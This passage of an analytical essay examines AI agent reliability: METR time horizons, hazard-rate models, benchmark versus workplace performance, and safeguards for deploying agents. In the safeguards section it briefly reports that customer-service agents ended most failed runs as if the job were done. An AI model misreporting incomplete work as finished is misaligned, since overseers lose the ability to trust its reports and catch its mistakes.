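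| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | About 1 hour 10 minutes | 0.10 |

The first row is Ord's comparison, and he considered 0.25 close enough given the noise. The forum user tdko reported the GPT-5 figures, which predate METR's larger task suite. The newer models fall further short. Between the first and last rows, the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold, while the 80% horizon grew less than fivefold.

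Some of that gap comes from the method. Errors in the human completion times tend to lower 80% horizons, and they raise 50% horizons for the strongest models. When METR tried to correct for this, Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 0.17. Three other curves gave corrected ratios of 0.18 to 0.20. All these ratios are rough, but they are well below 0.32.

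A few failures at easy tasks also have a surprisingly large effect on the estimated horizons. METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine because the fitted curve could now drop more steeply. METR also tried assuming that a model fails at least one task in 200, however short the task is. If agents really do have this minimum failure rate, they have no 99.9% horizon, and longer horizons at lower reliability won't give them one until developers remove the cause of the easy failures.

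Ord has since changed his mind, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he accepts a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton in which the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task continues. Hamilton used a Weibull curve, which adds one number, *κ*, to Ord's formula, making the success rate 0.5^((*t*/*h*)^*κ*). Ord's original model is the case where *κ* is 1. According to *The Half-Life Tax*, Hamilton found values of about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. Larger models failed less often, but their curves were not shaped differently.

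High reliability takes much longer to reach when *κ* is lower. If *κ* is 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon, and each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by another 46.

| Doubling time | 50% to 99%, constant hazard | Each further nine | 50% to 99%, *κ* = 0.6 | Each further nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 43 months | 23 months | 71 months | 39 months |
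| 4 months | 24 months | 13 months | 41 months | 22 months |
| 3 months | 18 months | 10 months | 31 months | 17 months |

For Opus 4.6, the constant-hazard model gives a 99% horizon of ten minutes. The Weibull curve with *κ* at 0.6 gives 37 seconds, and METR's own curve gives 19 seconds. The data cannot show which estimate is most accurate, because all three curves are extrapolations from the middle of the range.

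Results for humans suggest that such extrapolation can go badly wrong. People in METR's original study succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks. With a constant hazard, they should have succeeded less than 1% of the time on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Hamilton's value for humans, about 0.37, gives 22%, which fits very well. Extended to shorter tasks, though, the same curve implies that skilled people are 99% reliable only on tasks lasting less than a tenth of a second.

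Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mix of easy and hard tasks can make the average hazard appear to decline even if each task's own hazard is constant, because the hard tasks fail early and the easy ones survive. METR's data contain such a mix. Of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that can tell in advance which tasks an agent will always complete could rely on it for much longer tasks than its 99% horizon suggests. If the company can't tell, even the 80% horizon may be too optimistic. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. The correction delays forecasts by no more than about a year, since a tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings.

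Equal steps in the horizon may not be equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated from the data how difficulty grows with task length and found that two-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than half-hour tasks. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rises steadily. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A 99% horizon could stay at a couple of minutes for a long time and then jump, which no calculation of months per nine would predict.

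### Horizons at work

METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. The people it times have little background on the task, so a two-hour horizon refers to work that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. METR also uses a program, rather than a colleague's judgment, to check whether the result is good enough.

Internal data from OpenAI and Google suggest that AI models' time horizons in real work are much shorter than those inferred from benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with METR-style horizons that forecasters infer from a model's scores on other benchmarks. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the best model available on 1 September, the inferred 80% horizon was 26.7 hours. Naam puts that at 133 times OpenAI's central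 estimate, which would make OpenAI's estimate about 12 minutes.

The OpenAI figures come from *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's report on how coding agents affect its research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents there completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. If 46% is the success rate at three hours, Ord's original model predicts an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes. The estimate of 12 minutes is much lower, which again fits a curve with a long, shallow slope, although the two figures may not cover the same period.

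Naam takes the gap as a reason to distrust forecasts of imminent superintelligence. The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because tasks that nobody could complete as described make a high success rate much harder to reach. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80%. If 20% are impossible, no agent has an 80% horizon of any length. Naam discusses this objection, but answering it would require knowing how often OpenAI's own staff succeed at the same requests. Still, a manager deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised cares about all the tasks it receives, including the poorly specified ones.

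### One success or every attempt

Everything so far assumes that each failure counts, but in some work a single success is enough if somebody can recognise it. An agent that succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt succeeds at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For a 95% chance of at least one success, *k* has to be about 3/*p*, which is the rule of three rearranged.

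An agent that makes 3,000 independent attempts and needs only one success has a 95% chance of getting it if its success rate is 0.1% per attempt. If it needs all 3,000 attempts to succeed, it must have a success rate of about 99.998% per attempt for the same chance. An AI that halves its failure rate every year would meet the first standard while its success rate was still far below 50%, but it would not meet the second until almost 15 years after it reached 50%.

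Mathematical proof is the clearest case of work that needs only one success. A valid proof is worth having however many attempts failed before it, and a proof checker, a program that verifies each logical step, can reject the failures with little computation. AI has improved quickly at this work. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve school competition problems in 2024. By 2025 they were winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 AI produced hundreds of important results and took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

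The models must also have become much better at mathematics, because retries don't help with systematic failures and so can't explain all of the speed. Easy checking also helps in training, because a developer can reward a model for every correct answer without paying a person to judge it. But without a checker, an equally skilled model would have been far less useful, because mathematicians would have had to search through many plausible but wrong proofs to find the correct one.

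When an agent rarely succeeds, its checker must accept bad answers even more rarely, or much of what it accepts will be wrong. The same arithmetic makes most alarms false in screening for a rare disease. Suppose an agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and a reviewer wrongly accepts one bad answer in 1,000. Then about half of the accepted answers are bad. A formal proof checker almost never accepts a bad answer, but a busy expert reading a research proposal often does. With that kind of reviewer, extra attempts soon stop helping and can even make matters worse by producing more convincing errors.

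Driving is at the other extreme. A car's software can consider many possible paths, but it has to choose the best by predicting what will happen, because the car can drive only one. If the car hits a pedestrian, it can't undo the collision and try another path.

### Karpathy and Patel a year apart

Karpathy applied the lesson of self-driving cars to AI in general. When Patel asked him in October 2025 why he spoke of a decade of agents instead of a year of agents, he listed abilities that agents lacked, such as learning continually from experience and using a computer well. He thought these problems were solvable but hard. His estimate of ten years was an intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions succeed and fail, and his years at Tesla reinforced it. He expected production software to need a "march of nines", adding one nine of reliability at a time, as self-driving had.

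Patel's forecast moved the other way. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Mathematics was a large part of the reason. Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is now good at, because researchers mostly need to find out whether a new recipe trains a better model, and they can test that by experiment. Trying thousands of ideas would be a poor way to deepen human understanding of mathematics, but a very good way to improve an AI system. As an example, Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier from existing ideas.

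Patel also points to changes inside the companies. METR spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. Anthropic said its model Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

These arguments conflict less than the dates suggest. Karpathy was asking when a company could employ an agent as it employs a person, which includes much work where every failure matters. Patel is asking when AI could make discoveries, and one good discovery can make up for many failed experiments. Patel agrees in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits them in ordinary jobs. But Patel expects AI that does research to remove those limits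 quickly, whereas Karpathy's estimate did not allow for AI doing research on that scale.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Full automation is the more demanding milestone because it includes the jobs with the strictest reliability thresholds, so a forecast for one milestone should not be used as a forecast for the other.

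### How far driving is a guide to software and research

Reliability is hard to achieve in driving because mistakes take effect within seconds, nobody can undo them, and the car shares the road with people who never agreed to the test. Most software is safer to deploy because developers can run it in a test environment, read the code before release, give it to 1% of users first and restore the old version if something breaks.

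Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 10% of its changes to a program. Automatic tests catch 90% of those mistakes, a reviewer catches 80% of the rest, and engineers reverse 90% of what gets through before it does harm. One change in 5,000 then causes harm. The safeguards add 2.7 nines of reliability, equivalent to nine years of improvement if the agent's error rate halves each year.

Those figures hold only if the safeguards fail independently. If the same model writes the code and the tests, it may misunderstand the task the same way twice, and the tests might catch only half of the mistakes. A reviewer who has come to trust the agent might catch 20% of what remains. With the same chance of reversal, one change in 250 causes harm, and the safeguards add only 1.4 nines. Mistakes can be reversed only if someone notices them, and the customer-service agents ended most of their failed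 runs as if the job were done.

Research tolerates failure even better, at least when ideas can be tested with cheap experiments. Most human ideas fail too. If one in ten of a good researcher's ideas works, an AI with a success rate of one in 50 can be more productive by trying 100 times as many. Failure is harder to tolerate, as in driving, when testing an idea requires a very large training run, because a laboratory can afford few attempts.

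The march of nines doesn't describe the problem AI has with some research tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent with no useful results hasn't succeeded once, let alone reached its first nine, and more retries would only give METR's staff more bad designs to review. The missing skill here may be judgement, and we can't infer much from driving or mathematics about how long models will take to acquire it.

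Driving remains a good comparison for software tasks where a mistake spreads before anyone can stop it. An agent can't undo publishing private records, sending money to the wrong account or deleting the only copy of a database. An agent with permission to take such actions needs many more nines of reliability than one that only proposes changes, even if both use the same model. Companies can therefore use agents years earlier by withholding those permissions, much as Waymo could carry passengers on city streets while its cars were still making mistakes on freeways.
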